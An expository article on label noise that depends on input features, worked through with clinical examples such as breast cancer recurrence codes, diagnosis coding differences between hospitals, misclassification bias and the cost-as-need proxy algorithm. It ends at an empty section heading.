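# Label noise that depends on the input features, and the choice between repairing labels and modelling their errors

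## How label errors can depend on the inputs

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that pair a set of features with a label, the answer the program should produce. The features might be a patient's age, blood results and past diagnoses, with the label "diabetes" or "no diabetes", or the pixels of a photograph, with the label "cat" or "dog". Training searches for a model whose outputs match the labels as closely as possible, in the hope that it will also be right about new cases. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes as picking, from the models under consideration, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. A "mistake" here is a disagreement with the recorded label, and the procedure never checks whether that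 label is correct.

The labels in a dataset are often wrong. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, list some common causes: data-entry mistakes, diseases that even experts find hard to diagnose, and imperfect algorithms used because labelling by hand would cost too much. The *true label* is the outcome one wants to predict, whether or not anyone recorded it. The *recorded label* is the one in the dataset. Any difference between them is *label noise*. The term is slightly misleading, because "noise" suggests random errors that average out, and much label noise does not.

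People with bad labels can get better ones, or keep the bad ones and model their errors. Which option is worth the money, and whether either is necessary, depends more on what the error rate varies with than on how many labels are wrong.

### Uniform, class-dependent and feature-dependent noise

*Uniform noise* has the same error rate for every example, as when a clerk hits the wrong key one time in fifty regardless of the patient. Theorists call it random classification noise or symmetric noise.

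*Class-dependent noise*, usually called "class-conditional" in technical writing, occurs at a rate that depends only on the true label. A disease register has this kind of noise if it misses 30% of true cases among old and young, rich and poor alike, and almost never records a false one. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who mislabel wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, regardless of the picture's background or angle.

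Label noise is *feature-dependent* when the error rate varies with the inputs. For example, a radiologist is more likely to misread a blurry X-ray than a sharp one. Machine-learning researchers call this instance-dependent noise, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the current definition, in which the chance of an error may depend on both the input and the true label. Some theorems need a narrower version, in which examples with the same features have the same chance of a wrong label whether their true label is positive or negative. Readers can easily miss this important restriction when an abstract describes a method as robust to "instance-dependent noise".

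Epidemiologists sort label errors into two categories, where machine learning uses three. They describe a record by its *sensitivity*, the share of true positives that it shows as positive, and its *specificity*, the share of true negatives that it shows as negative. If both are the same in all the groups being compared, the misclassification is *nondifferential*, which covers uniform and class-dependent noise. If either differs between groups, the misclassification is *differential*, which machine learning calls feature-dependent noise. The traditional teaching is that nondifferential errors in a yes/no variable weaken an association, at least on average, whereas differential errors can bias it in either direction.

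A third vocabulary, adapted from the statistics of missing data, describes labels as "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" or "noisy not at random". These terms are best avoided without a definition because sources use them differently. Diochnos classifies feature-dependent errors that arise by chance as "noisy at random" and reserves "not at random" for adversaries who corrupt labels on purpose. An older, widely used survey by Frénay and Verleysen classifies the same feature-dependent errors as "not at random".

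### What a model trained on recorded labels converges to

Take a yes/no outcome, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, and write x for the patient's features. Four quantities are enough:

- p(x) is the true risk: the probability that someone with features x has the disease.
- s(x) is the sensitivity among people with features x: the probability that a true case among them has a positive record. Another name for it is the recording propensity.
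- f(x) is the false positive rate: the probability that a healthy person with features x has a positive record anyway.
- q(x) is the probability that someone with features x has a positive record, rightly or wrongly.

A positive record can come about in two ways. Either the person has the disease and the record shows it, which happens with probability s(x)p(x), or the person does not have it and the record shows it all the same, which happens with probability f(x)(1 − p(x)). Adding the two gives

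q(x) = s(x)p(x) + f(x)(1 − p(x)).

Cannings and colleagues set up their theory with this equation, as do Zhu, Zhang and Ren in different notation. The equation is only the rule for adding up probabilities, so it holds whatever causes the errors.

The training data contain features and recorded labels, but not true labels. Among patients who share the features x, a fraction close to q(x) have a positive record. A model that outputs a probability gets its lowest average penalty, under squared error or the commonly used logarithmic loss, by outputting exactly that fraction. The output of a flexible enough model therefore approaches q(x) as the amount of data grows. More data do not change the distance between q(x) and p(x), because the equation does not include the number of patients.

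Whether that distance matters depends on the use. Rearranged, the equation reads

q(x) = f(x) + (s(x) − f(x))p(x).

Suppose s and f are the same for everyone, and s is larger than f. Then q is a straight line in p with a positive slope, so patients with higher true risk also have higher recorded risk. The recorded risks are wrong (with s at 60% and no false positives, every one is 40% too low), but they rank patients correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a programme that will offer a scan to the thousand people at highest risk. It is also enough to achieve the best possible AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. Requiring s to exceed f is a mild condition, because it means that a sick person is more likely to have a positive record than a healthy person. Zhu, Zhang and Ren state it as the requirement that the two error rates, 1 − s and f,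 sum to less than one.

If s and f vary with x, the line has a different slope and starting point for different people, so patients can appear in the wrong order of risk in the records. With no false positives, one patient ranks above another in the records when s times p is larger for the first. Two patients therefore swap order when the one at higher risk has the lower s, and s differs between them by a larger ratio than p does.

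### Two clinics

Clinics A and B have 10,000 patients each. The disease affects 10% of patients at A and 15% at B. Neither clinic ever records the disease in a healthy patient. Clinic A records 90% of its true cases, while clinic B records 45%. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show the case where both clinics record 60%.

| | True cases | Sensitivity | Recorded cases | Recorded rate |
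|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1,000 (10%) | 90% | 900 | 9% |
| Clinic B | 1,500 (15%) | 45% | 675 | 6.75% |
| Clinic A, equal recording | 1,000 (10%) | 60% | 600 | 6% |
| Clinic B, equal recording | 1,500 (15%) | 60% | 900 | 9% |

Disease is one and a half times as common at clinic B as at clinic A, but A records twice the share of its cases that B does, so A's recorded rate is higher. If both clinics recorded 60% of their cases, both recorded rates would be too low, but B's would correctly be the higher one.

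The overall error rate doesn't show whether errors depend on the inputs. When the clinics record diagnoses at unequal rates, they miss 925 of their 2,500 true cases, or 37%. When they record at equal rates, they miss 1,000, or 40%, but only this second dataset ranks the clinics correctly. An audit that reports a single error rate leaves out how that rate varies with the inputs, which determines whether the errors do harm.

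Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. With 10,000 patients per clinic, chance moves each recorded rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and with a million it moves them by about 0.03. But A's recorded rate stays 2.25 points above B's, while B's true rate is 5 points above A's. A health authority that sends extra staff wherever the predicted risk exceeds 8% would send them to A and not to B, even though both clinics' true rates exceed 8% and B needs the staff more.

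### When one process shapes both the features and the label

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) starts from a diagram of a cancer classifier to explain why the error rate might vary with the features. A hidden variable represents whether the person really has cancer. One arrow runs from it to the biomarkers, which are the features, and another to the diagnosis, which is the recorded label and may be wrong.

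For most medical records, this diagram needs one more variable, contact with care. An arrow runs from it to the features, because someone who sees a doctor often has more test results, diagnosis codes and drugs on file. A second arrow runs from it to the recorded label, because more visits give a doctor more chances to notice the disease and write it down. Coding habits also affect both the features and the label. A clinic that codes thoroughly records more background conditions, which a model uses as features, and more cases of the disease the model is meant to predict.

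In the diagram without contact with care, the features and the recorded label are connected only through the disease. Adding contact with care connects them a second way, because it affects both the features and the record. A model trained to predict the record will use both connections. For instance, the number of past tests will predict a positive record partly because sick people get tested and partly because tested people get diagnosed, and the fitted weight on that number combines the two effects. At clinics A and B, this mixing is enough to reverse the conclusion. Deleting the clinic's name from the data may do little good, since A's patients have fuller files and a flexible model can use that difference to distinguish the clinics.

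The recorded labels cannot separate the two connections either. A true rate of 15% with a sensitivity of 45% gives a recorded rate of 6.75%, and so does a true rate of 7.5% with a sensitivity of 90%. Collecting more such records would not show which pair is correct, so statisticians say that the true rate is not identifiable from them.

Sometimes the feature itself produces the error, without a shared cause, as with the blurry X-ray. The equation for q(x) is the same in both cases, but the repair differs. A second reader or a sharper image can correct the X-ray's label, whereas the patients clinic B missed may have no image to reread, so someone would have to test them.

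### Wrong labels and proxy labels

A label can also fail by correctly recording the wrong thing. An *erroneous label* is a false entry for the outcome of interest, such as "no diabetes" for a patient who has diabetes. A *proxy label* records a different, easier quantity that stands in for the outcome. For example, an insurer that wants to know who needs care might train a model on what each person's care cost, which can be recorded accurately and still differ from need.

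The same equation covers both cases because it holds for any two yes/no variables, even if the recorded label was never an attempt at the true one. Let the true label be "has high health need" and the recorded one "had high costs". Then s(x) is the probability that a person with features x and high need has high costs, and f(x) is the same probability for a person with features x and low need. If high-need people in one group get less care than high-need people in another, s(x) is lower for the first group, and a model trained on costs ranks them too low for the same reason that clinic B is ranked too low.

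Erroneous labels and proxies need different repairs. An auditor can find erroneous labels by checking a sample against the patients' charts, but will find nothing wrong by checking costs against invoices, because a proxy can be recorded correctly. Repairing a proxy requires agreeing on what the label was meant to measure, then measuring that instead. Many real labels have both problems. For example, a billing code for sepsis is a proxy for the disease and can also be mistyped.

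### When noise leaves the best classifier or the best ranking unchanged

Theorists have looked for conditions under which a learner can ignore label noise. The results are better than one might expect, but they concern two different goals, and a guarantee for one is not a guarantee for the other. The first goal is to find the *best classifier*, the yes-or-no rule that makes the fewest mistakes, which predicts yes when p(x) is above one half. The second is to find the *best ranking*, which orders people by p(x).

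Uniform noise is the friendliest case. Diochnos sets out the central fact, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. Say that every label has a chance η of being flipped, and that a model is wrong about the truth a fraction e of the time. The model disagrees with a recorded label either when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong, and the two together come to

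η + e(1 − 2η).

As long as the noise rate η is below one half, a model with a smaller true error also has a smaller expected disagreement with the recorded labels. At 20% noise, a model that errs 5% of the time disagrees with the labels 23% of the time, and one that errs 10% of the time disagrees 26% of the time. The noise narrows the gap between the two models from 5 percentage points to 3, but more data can make up for this. In the bound that Diochnos proves, which assumes a finite set of candidate models that includes the true rule, the number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is 25 times the noiseless figure at 40% noise and 100 times at 45%.

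Even the effect of random label errors depends on how the model learns. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. The best achievable error was 7.0%. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, got close to it as the training set grew. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class and derives the boundary from those curves, had been the best of the three on clean labels. With noisy labels, its error stayed above 7.0% however many examples it had. The ordering result does not apply to this method because it does not choose a boundary by counting mistakes.

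For feature-dependent noise the main positive result comes from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*. They assume the narrower version: the flip rate ρ(x) may vary with the features as it likes, but it is the same for true positives and true negatives, and it stays below one half. Substituting this into the equation for q(x) gives

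q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (p(x) − ½).

The factor in front is always positive, so q and p are always on the same side of one half, and the best classifier does not change. Menon and colleagues also show that a model's excess error on the true labels is at most its excess error on the recorded labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ), with ρ at its highest value. The result assumes a model flexible enough to get close to the best classifier for the recorded labels, which they concede limits its practical use.

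Two restrictions matter more for medicine. First, the guarantee holds only at a cut-off of one half. Someone who wants to treat everyone with a true risk above t has to select people whose recorded risk is above t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t), and ρ(x) is unknown. With t at 10%, the right cut-off on recorded risk is 14% for patients with a 5% flip rate and 26% for patients with a 20% flip rate. Second, recorded risk can still rank patients in the wrong order. A patient with a true risk of 90% and a flip rate of 40% has a recorded risk of 58%, which is lower than that of a patient with a true risk of 60% and a flip rate of zero.

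Menon and colleagues show that the best ranking for the recorded labels is also the best ranking for the true ones if the noise meets three conditions, which they call boundary-consistent noise. First, the flip rates must depend on the features only through a score that orders people as the true risk does. Second, the flip rates must be highest for the hard cases, people whose risk is near one half. Third, the flip rate for true positives minus the flip rate for true negatives must not rise as the risk rises. These conditions describe annotators who get confused by difficult pictures reasonably well. The two clinics break the third condition because the flip rate for true positives rises from 10% at A to 55% at the riskier clinic B, while no true negatives are flipped at either clinic.

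Under-recording of the kind the clinics practise falls outside the narrower version altogether, since it only ever turns positives into negatives. Cannings and colleagues cover this more general case. Put in terms of s and f, with s above f, their condition is that the best classifier survives as long as nobody's true risk lies between one half and

(½ − f(x)) / (s(x) − f(x)).

At a sensitivity of 60% with no false positives, a patient's recorded risk reaches 50% only when the true risk is at least 83%, so the prediction for a patient with a true risk of 70% changes from yes to no. At clinic B, where sensitivity is 45%, even a patient who certainly has the disease has a recorded risk of 45%, so a classifier trained on B's records would never predict the disease.

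Suppose the clinic is the only feature. The true risks at the two clinics are 10% and 15%, both well below one half, so the best classifier labels every patient "healthy", whether the records are perfect or bad. The condition holds, but the label errors still reverse the ranking of the clinics. A theorem about accuracy at a cut-off of one half therefore offers little reassurance for any disease that most people do not have.

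Oyen and colleagues ask how much label noise a classifier can tolerate when there are more than two classes. If wrong labels are spread evenly over all the other classes, the right label remains the most common one until the noise level reaches (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is 90% for ten. If all the wrong labels from a class go to a single other class, the limit is 50%. Feature-dependent noise has no such safe level, because 10% noise overall can mean that every label is wrong in a region that holds a tenth of the examples. Oyen and colleagues tested a small neural network on artificial data, with most of the wrong labels far from the boundaries between classes, where the examples are clearest. Accuracy fell significantly at noise levels of 10% and 20%.

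That noise was designed to do the most damage, and the effect was smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, 40% of labels were wrong and each class had one likely wrong label. An ordinary network reached 42% accuracy under class-dependent noise and 37% under feature-dependent noise. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same comparison gave 59% and 60%. Oyen and colleagues also point out that their theory applies only to the best possible classifier, and real networks may not behave like it.

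*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives the strictest limit. It measures, for each x, how much the recorded labels reveal about the right answer. With two classes the measure is (q(x) − ½)/(p(x) − ½), or zero if q and p lie on opposite sides of one half. If the measure may be low for a share ε of all cases, no method that has only recorded labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, however many examples it has. If the model is flexible enough, training that ignores the noise guarantees an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The two bounds are close together, so in the worst case a cleverer algorithm can gain almost nothing. (The clinics score 1.03 and 1.24 on this measure, better than the 1 that perfect records would get, which again shows that a result about yes/no accuracy has little to do with ranking.) Guaranteeing an error below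 ε/2 requires information that the recorded labels do not contain, either true labels for at least some of the cases or a defensible assumption about how s(x) and f(x) vary.

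## Breast cancer recurrence inferred from medical records

Cancer registries record a woman's first diagnosis of breast cancer, but most do not routinely record whether the cancer later came back. Reading her medical records is the surest way to find out, but doing this for a whole population is too slow and expensive. Researchers therefore infer recurrence from the codes that health services store for billing and administration. This inference becomes the label, and its errors depend on how doctors treat patients and how coders record the treatment.

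### How codes become a recorded recurrence

Holloway, Shabestari and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Breast Cancer Recurrence in Administrative Data*, built a rule of this kind for Ontario. A panel of cancer specialists listed events that probably mean the cancer has returned or a new breast tumour has appeared. The rule counts a woman as a case if her records show any of four events more than 180 days after her diagnosis: a relevant procedure with a matching diagnosis code, cancer drug treatment, radiotherapy, or death from breast cancer. The 180-day gap is meant to exclude treatment of the original tumour.

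Reviewers who did not know the rule's results then read the records of 2,245 women. The rule had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 94% when judged against their findings. It counted 16.5% of the women as cases, while the reviewers counted 13.0%. A third of the women the rule counted were false positives.

Many of the false positives had surgery more than six months after diagnosis for reasons other than recurrence. Some had a reconstruction or a preventive mastectomy, and others may have had chemotherapy before their first operation. The missed cases included women who received only palliative care, and probably women on hormone-blocking drugs, which Ontario's data cover only for people who are over 65 or on social assistance. The rule's sensitivity therefore probably varies with age and income, which researchers often want to study as causes of recurrence.

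*Identification of recurrences in women diagnosed with early invasive breast cancer* (2025) compared English routine data with a clinical trial's own records and found a more serious version of the problem. In both arms, cosmetic operations in the routine data were mistaken for recurrences. Ignoring such events in the first year largely fixed this, giving a ten-year risk of 38.6% in the control arm, against 35.6% in the trial's records. In the other arm, the trial treatment was probably also mistaken for treatment of a distant recurrence. Because this error affects only the treated patients, it makes the treatment appear to cause recurrences.

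### How coding practice affects the label

Medical coders label clinical notes with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, whose tenth revision, ICD-10, has more than 70,000 codes. Kim, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Noise*, had expert coders recheck 29,826 radiology notes. The experts kept the original set of codes for about 65% of notes. Two experts who checked the same note agreed only 72% of the time, so some changes reflect hard cases rather than clear mistakes.

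However, the original coders often entered a symptom, such as low back pain, when the note supported a specific diagnosis, such as a narrowed spinal canal. The official guideline accepts symptom codes when no definite diagnosis has been established. These errors depend on the features because they occur in notes that describe a diagnosis.

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the 100 most common codes on about 174,500 notes with their original codes. The classifiers learned the coders' habit. The experts gave the low back pain code to three of the ten notes that its classifier ranked highest. The other seven had a specific spinal diagnosis instead.

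To score the classifiers, Kim and colleagues used average precision, which reaches 100% when every note that should have a code ranks above every note that should not. The mean score was 88.5% against the original codes and 48.1% against the experts' codes. Random errors would have had the opposite effect, because a model that averages them out agrees better with correct labels than with noisy ones. (The paper gives these scores as means over all 100 codes, which cannot be right: only 32 codes lost more than 20 points, too few to lower the mean by 40. The same two scores appear later for 16 codes with known noise problems, which is probably what they describe.)

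Kim and colleagues then trained classifiers that put notes with an easily confused diagnosis code in a separate class. The score against the experts' codes rose to 63.3%, although the test set was small and the gain was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The score against the original codes fell to 73.5%, so a team that tested only on those codes would have rejected the model that scored higher against the experts' codes.

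Coding also differs between hospitals. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared codes with blood tests for seven conditions in about 59,000 admissions of children to a hospital in Toronto and 25,000 at Stanford in California. Blood tests suggested acute kidney injury in 7.7% of admissions in Toronto and 9.2% at Stanford. The corresponding codes appeared in 0.3% and 4.6% of admissions, or about one code for every 26 abnormal results in Toronto and one for every two at Stanford.

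Neutropenia, a shortage of a type of white blood cell, was coded more often at the hospital where severe cases were less common. In Toronto, 3.9% of admissions had severe neutropenia and 1.3% had the neutropenia code, while at Stanford the figures were 2.6% and 3.2%. Toronto also ran fewer tests per day, so its true rate may have been even higher. Across all the conditions, and including a group of Stanford adults, codes had a mean sensitivity of 20% and a mean specificity of 98%. Some missing codes are defensible, since a doctor need not diagnose a disease from every abnormal result, but that doesn't explain why two children's hospitals differ so much.

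Accuracy can vary within a health system too. *Risk Adjustment for Smoking Identified through Tobacco Use Diagnoses in Hospital Data* (2014) tested eight ways to identify smokers from hospital codes. The accuracy of all eight varied with patients' socioeconomic status, Indigenous status and number of other illnesses.

### How unequal accuracy creates false associations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Inflation of type I error rates due to differential misclassification*, measured how often unequal accuracy leads researchers to find an association that does not exist. They used data on women enrolled in Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system, who were diagnosed with breast cancer between 1993 and 2006. The data included both the true second breast cancers and those inferred from electronic records.

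Researchers had already developed algorithms for women diagnosed in those years. They applied a decision-tree method to the hand-reviewed records of 3,152 women with early breast cancer to find the combinations of procedures, diagnoses, prescriptions and registry entries that best predicted a second cancer. One version had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 99%. Another, designed to miss fewer cases, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 95%.

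Chen and colleagues simulated an exposure, such as a drug or a habit, that was unrelated to the true outcome. They also simulated a recorded outcome whose sensitivity and specificity could differ between exposed and unexposed women, and tested whether it was associated with the exposure. A test at the 5% level should find an association in 5% of simulations. It found an association in 36% of them when sensitivity was 85% in both groups and specificity was 80% in exposed women and 90% in unexposed women.

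Those accuracy gaps were assumptions, so the simulation does not show that any real exposure has this effect. A specificity of 80% is also much worse than the breast cancer algorithms achieved. But the 36% rejection rate may understate the risk of a false association in large databases. If 10% of women in each group have a recurrence, the assumed errors produce recorded rates of 26.5% and 17.5%. With a gap that wide, about 110 women per group are enough to produce a 36% rejection rate. With 1,000 per group, the test would find the false association more than 99% of the time.

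Chen and colleagues also found that unequal specificity did more damage than unequal sensitivity. Most women have no recurrence, so specificity affects more records than sensitivity. When 10% of women have a recurrence, a 10-point gap in sensitivity moves the recorded rates apart by 1 point, while a 10-point gap in specificity moves them apart by 9.

Even the 1-point gap is enough to mislead. Suppose 10% of women in each of two groups have a recurrence, nobody has a false record of one, and sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other. The recorded rates are 9% and 8%. A standard test compares the observed difference with its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, which for n people per group is

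√[(0.09 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n].

With 5,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.56 percentage points. The test indicates an association if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 1.09 points. The expected difference is 1 point, so the observed difference exceeds the threshold a little less than half the time. With 20,000 people per group, the threshold falls to 0.55 points, while the expected difference remains 1 point.

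| People per group | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of a false association |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 20,000 | 0.28 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | nearly 100% |

If label errors create a false association, a larger dataset makes it more statistically significant. A very small p-value from a million records is therefore weak evidence that an association is real, because it rules out only chance.

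### When outcome errors only weaken an association

Many researchers assume that errors in an outcome can only make an association look weaker, so that any association they do find must be at least as strong in reality. This is correct, on average, for the difference between two groups if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Subtracting one group's recorded rate from the other's gives

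q₁ − q₀ = (s − f)(p₁ − p₀),

where s is again the sensitivity and f is one minus the specificity. As long as s exceeds f, the recorded difference has the right sign and is no larger than the true one. If there is no true difference, there is no recorded difference either, apart from chance.

The relative risk, one group's rate divided by the other's, may not weaken at all. If there are no false positives and the records capture the same fraction s of recurrences in both groups, the true rates p₁ and p₀ are recorded as sp₁ and sp₀, and s cancels in the division. Missing half of the recurrences in each group therefore leaves the relative risk unchanged.

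False positives weaken the estimated effect of a risk factor, especially for rare diseases. Hill, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of outcome misclassification in risk effect modeling in cancer population studies*, simulated cohorts of 50,000 people in which about 2% developed cancer. With no false positives, a sensitivity of 80% changed the estimate by less than 1%. With perfect sensitivity, a specificity of 99.5% made the estimate 23% too small, because it added about 245 false cases to 975 true ones. In that case, only 4% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. In smaller cohorts the intervals are wider and contain it more often, although the bias is no smaller.

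This protection is lost when accuracy differs between the groups. With no false positives, the recorded relative risk equals the true one multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities, so whether it is too high or too low depends on which group has the better records.

| True rates, groups 0 and 1 | Sensitivities | Recorded rates | Effect on the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 90% and 80% | 9% and 8% | Created |
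| 10% and 12% | 90% and 75% | 9% and 9% | Hidden |
| 10% and 12% | 90% and 60% | 9% and 7.2% | Reversed |
| 10% and 12% | 75% and 90% | 7.5% and 10.8% | Exaggerated |

Hill and colleagues simulated records with a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 75.7% in the other. The estimated effect was 22% too small when the higher-risk group had the lower sensitivity, and 17% too large when it had the higher sensitivity.

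Labelling errors do not always distort the results of real studies. In *New method for determining breast cancer recurrence-free survival* (2022), researchers in Alberta compared results from three recurrence algorithms with those from chart review. For two of the algorithms, every hazard ratio (a comparison of how fast an event occurs in two groups) was consistent with the charts. The third, which was the most sensitive, gave an inconsistent result for chemotherapy. The study suggests this happened because only ten women with a recurrence had not had chemotherapy, so a few wrong labels could change the comparison.

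### Correcting a rate when its accuracy is known

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Solving the equation q = sp + f(1 − p) for p gives

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the 2,245 women in Ontario, the recorded rate was 16.5%, so the formula gives (0.165 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.94 − 1), or 13.3%. The reviewers found 13.0%, and the difference comes from rounding. In the two-group example, the formula recovers the true rate of 10% in both groups from recorded rates of 9% and 8%.

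The correction has to use each group's own error rates. An analyst who used the average sensitivity of 85% for both groups would get 10.6% and 9.4%, and would still find a false association. For a prediction model, the correction has to use the error rates at each value of x.

Small mistakes in the error rates can also greatly change the corrected recurrence rate. Holloway and colleagues' rule counted 11.9% of the 31,782 women in their Ontario cohort as cases. Correcting for the accuracy found on review lowers this to 7.5%. If specificity were 92% instead of 94%, the corrected rate would be 5.1%, and at 96% it would be 9.8%. A two-point difference in specificity is plausible because the reviewers deliberately sampled a higher proportion of women with advanced tumours than the cohort contained.

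Comparing sensitivity between groups requires checking many records. With 100 true recurrences in each group, estimated sensitivities of 90% and 80% have standard errors of 3 and 4 points, which is barely enough precision to tell them apart. If 10% of women have a recurrence, reviewers must check about 1,000 records per group to find 100. Some statistical models estimate error rates without checked records, but they need stronger assumptions.

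### Quantitative bias analysis and the hepatitis C study

When researchers know the error rates only roughly, they can carry that uncertainty into the result. Epidemiologists call this *quantitative bias analysis*. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, set out a version that works from a checked sample:

1. Estimate how likely a patient is to have the disease with a code and without one, separately for each group under comparison.
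2. Draw a plausible value for each of these probabilities, allowing for the size of the checked sample.
3. Use the drawn values to simulate a true disease status for every patient whose status is unknown.
4. Calculate the relative risk from the simulated statuses, and add the random variation expected in a study of that size.
5. Repeat the last three steps many times, and report the middle result and the range that contains 95% of them.

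Goldstein and colleagues applied the method to chronic hepatitis C at a city health centre with 3,773 adult patients. Of these, 77 had a code for the infection, and chart review and follow-up confirmed 47 of them. The researchers estimated how many infections the codes missed using a later period when the centre offered testing to everyone. Among 341 tested patients without a code, 5 were infected. They estimated the true rate at 2.6% (range 1.3% to 4.8%), compared with 1.2% for confirmed cases alone.

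The study also reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92% for the codes. These figures should not be used in the simple correction formula, where they give an impossible true rate of −7% when 2% of patients are coded. The checked sample included every patient with a code but only 341 without one, so missed infections look too rare and false codes too common. Scaling the 5 infections found among those 341 up to all 3,696 patients without a code gives a sensitivity of about 46% and a specificity of about 99%. The bias analysis avoids this problem because it uses the probability of infection given the code, which sampling by code does not distort.

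Goldstein and colleagues then found that non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have a code for hepatitis C (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.98). After the bias analysis, the ratio for the infection itself was 1.03 (range 0.59 to 1.86). Doctors may have been more likely to look for the infection in non-White patients, in which case the codes missed a larger share of infected White patients.

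This demonstrates the method well but is poor evidence about hepatitis C. The ratio falls mainly because, among patients without a code, about 2% of White patients had the infection, compared with about 1% of non-White patients. Both figures come from the same 5 positive tests, so one more or one fewer in either group would change the answer considerably. The checked sample was too small to split by race, so Goldstein and colleagues enlarged it 100-fold for this analysis, treating 418 checked patients as about 41,800. The resulting range therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about the error rates.

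### Three definitions of breast cancer in one database

Without a checked sample, researchers can still test how much their results depend on the definition they choose. Chiang, Chiang and Koo (2026), in *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, did this for new cases of invasive breast cancer in TriNetX, a network that pools records from many health care organisations. Requiring one diagnosis code identified 1,450,233 women, requiring a second code within 90 days identified 678,739, and requiring one code plus evidence of treatment identified 578,576.

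Chiang and colleagues then paired women identified by different definitions who were similar in age, race, other illnesses and a few further characteristics. In follow-up ending one, three and five years after diagnosis, the death rate in the code-plus-treatment group was 1.26 to 1.32 times that in the one-code group, and the rate in the two-code group was 1.13 to 1.14 times that in the one-code group. Emergency visits showed a similar pattern.

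The stricter definitions do not necessarily give better labels. A single code may come from a test that ruled cancer out, and including healthy women lowers the death rate. But requiring treatment may also select women with more serious disease or more complete records, and the matching did not account for tumour stage. Without a record review, Chiang and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Reviewing a sample of the roughly 870,000 women with a code but no qualifying treatment would show how many of them had cancer.

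## Health care costs used as a measure of health need

A well-known proxy label comes from an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to its inputs, scores and training label, and to the patients' later health.

### The algorithm and its label

Care management programmes give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most, on the assumption that these are the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Spending was the label, and the health system treated the prediction as a measure of need. The hospital in the study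 automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg), more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

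To express the gap in terms of programme places, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm would not achieve this increase, because the swaps use the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, and only ever replace White patients with Black ones. Models that the researchers trained to predict health raised the share by much less.

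### Why the algorithm seemed sound

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, meaning that patients with the same score had similar costs regardless of race. At the median score, care over the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A developer who compared the predictions with the label for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

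Two cruder checks would also have been reassuring. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the group above the cut-off, so they did not seem to be missing out. They also cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Roughly speaking, then, their extra illness added $2,700 to the average bill and lower spending on the same illness took $1,800 off, which left a difference of $900 in the direction that hides the problem. (If one compares patients with the same specific illnesses, the shortfall is $1,144.)

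A model that predicts cost perfectly can still be miscalibrated for need. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on one group of patients and $1,600 on another. A correct prediction of $8,000 then means four conditions for a patient in the first group and five for a patient in the second. Better cost prediction cannot remove this difference, because it comes from unequal spending per condition.

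Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why spending differs. Poorer patients have trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, even with insurance. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or meet doctors who take their symptoms less seriously. The kinds of spending also differed, with Black patients having lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

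*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check. That is true if the check covers only whether cost is well measured and predictable. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But comparing scores with later health in each racial group is also an ordinary test, and it exposed the problem.

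### How the score differed by race without using race

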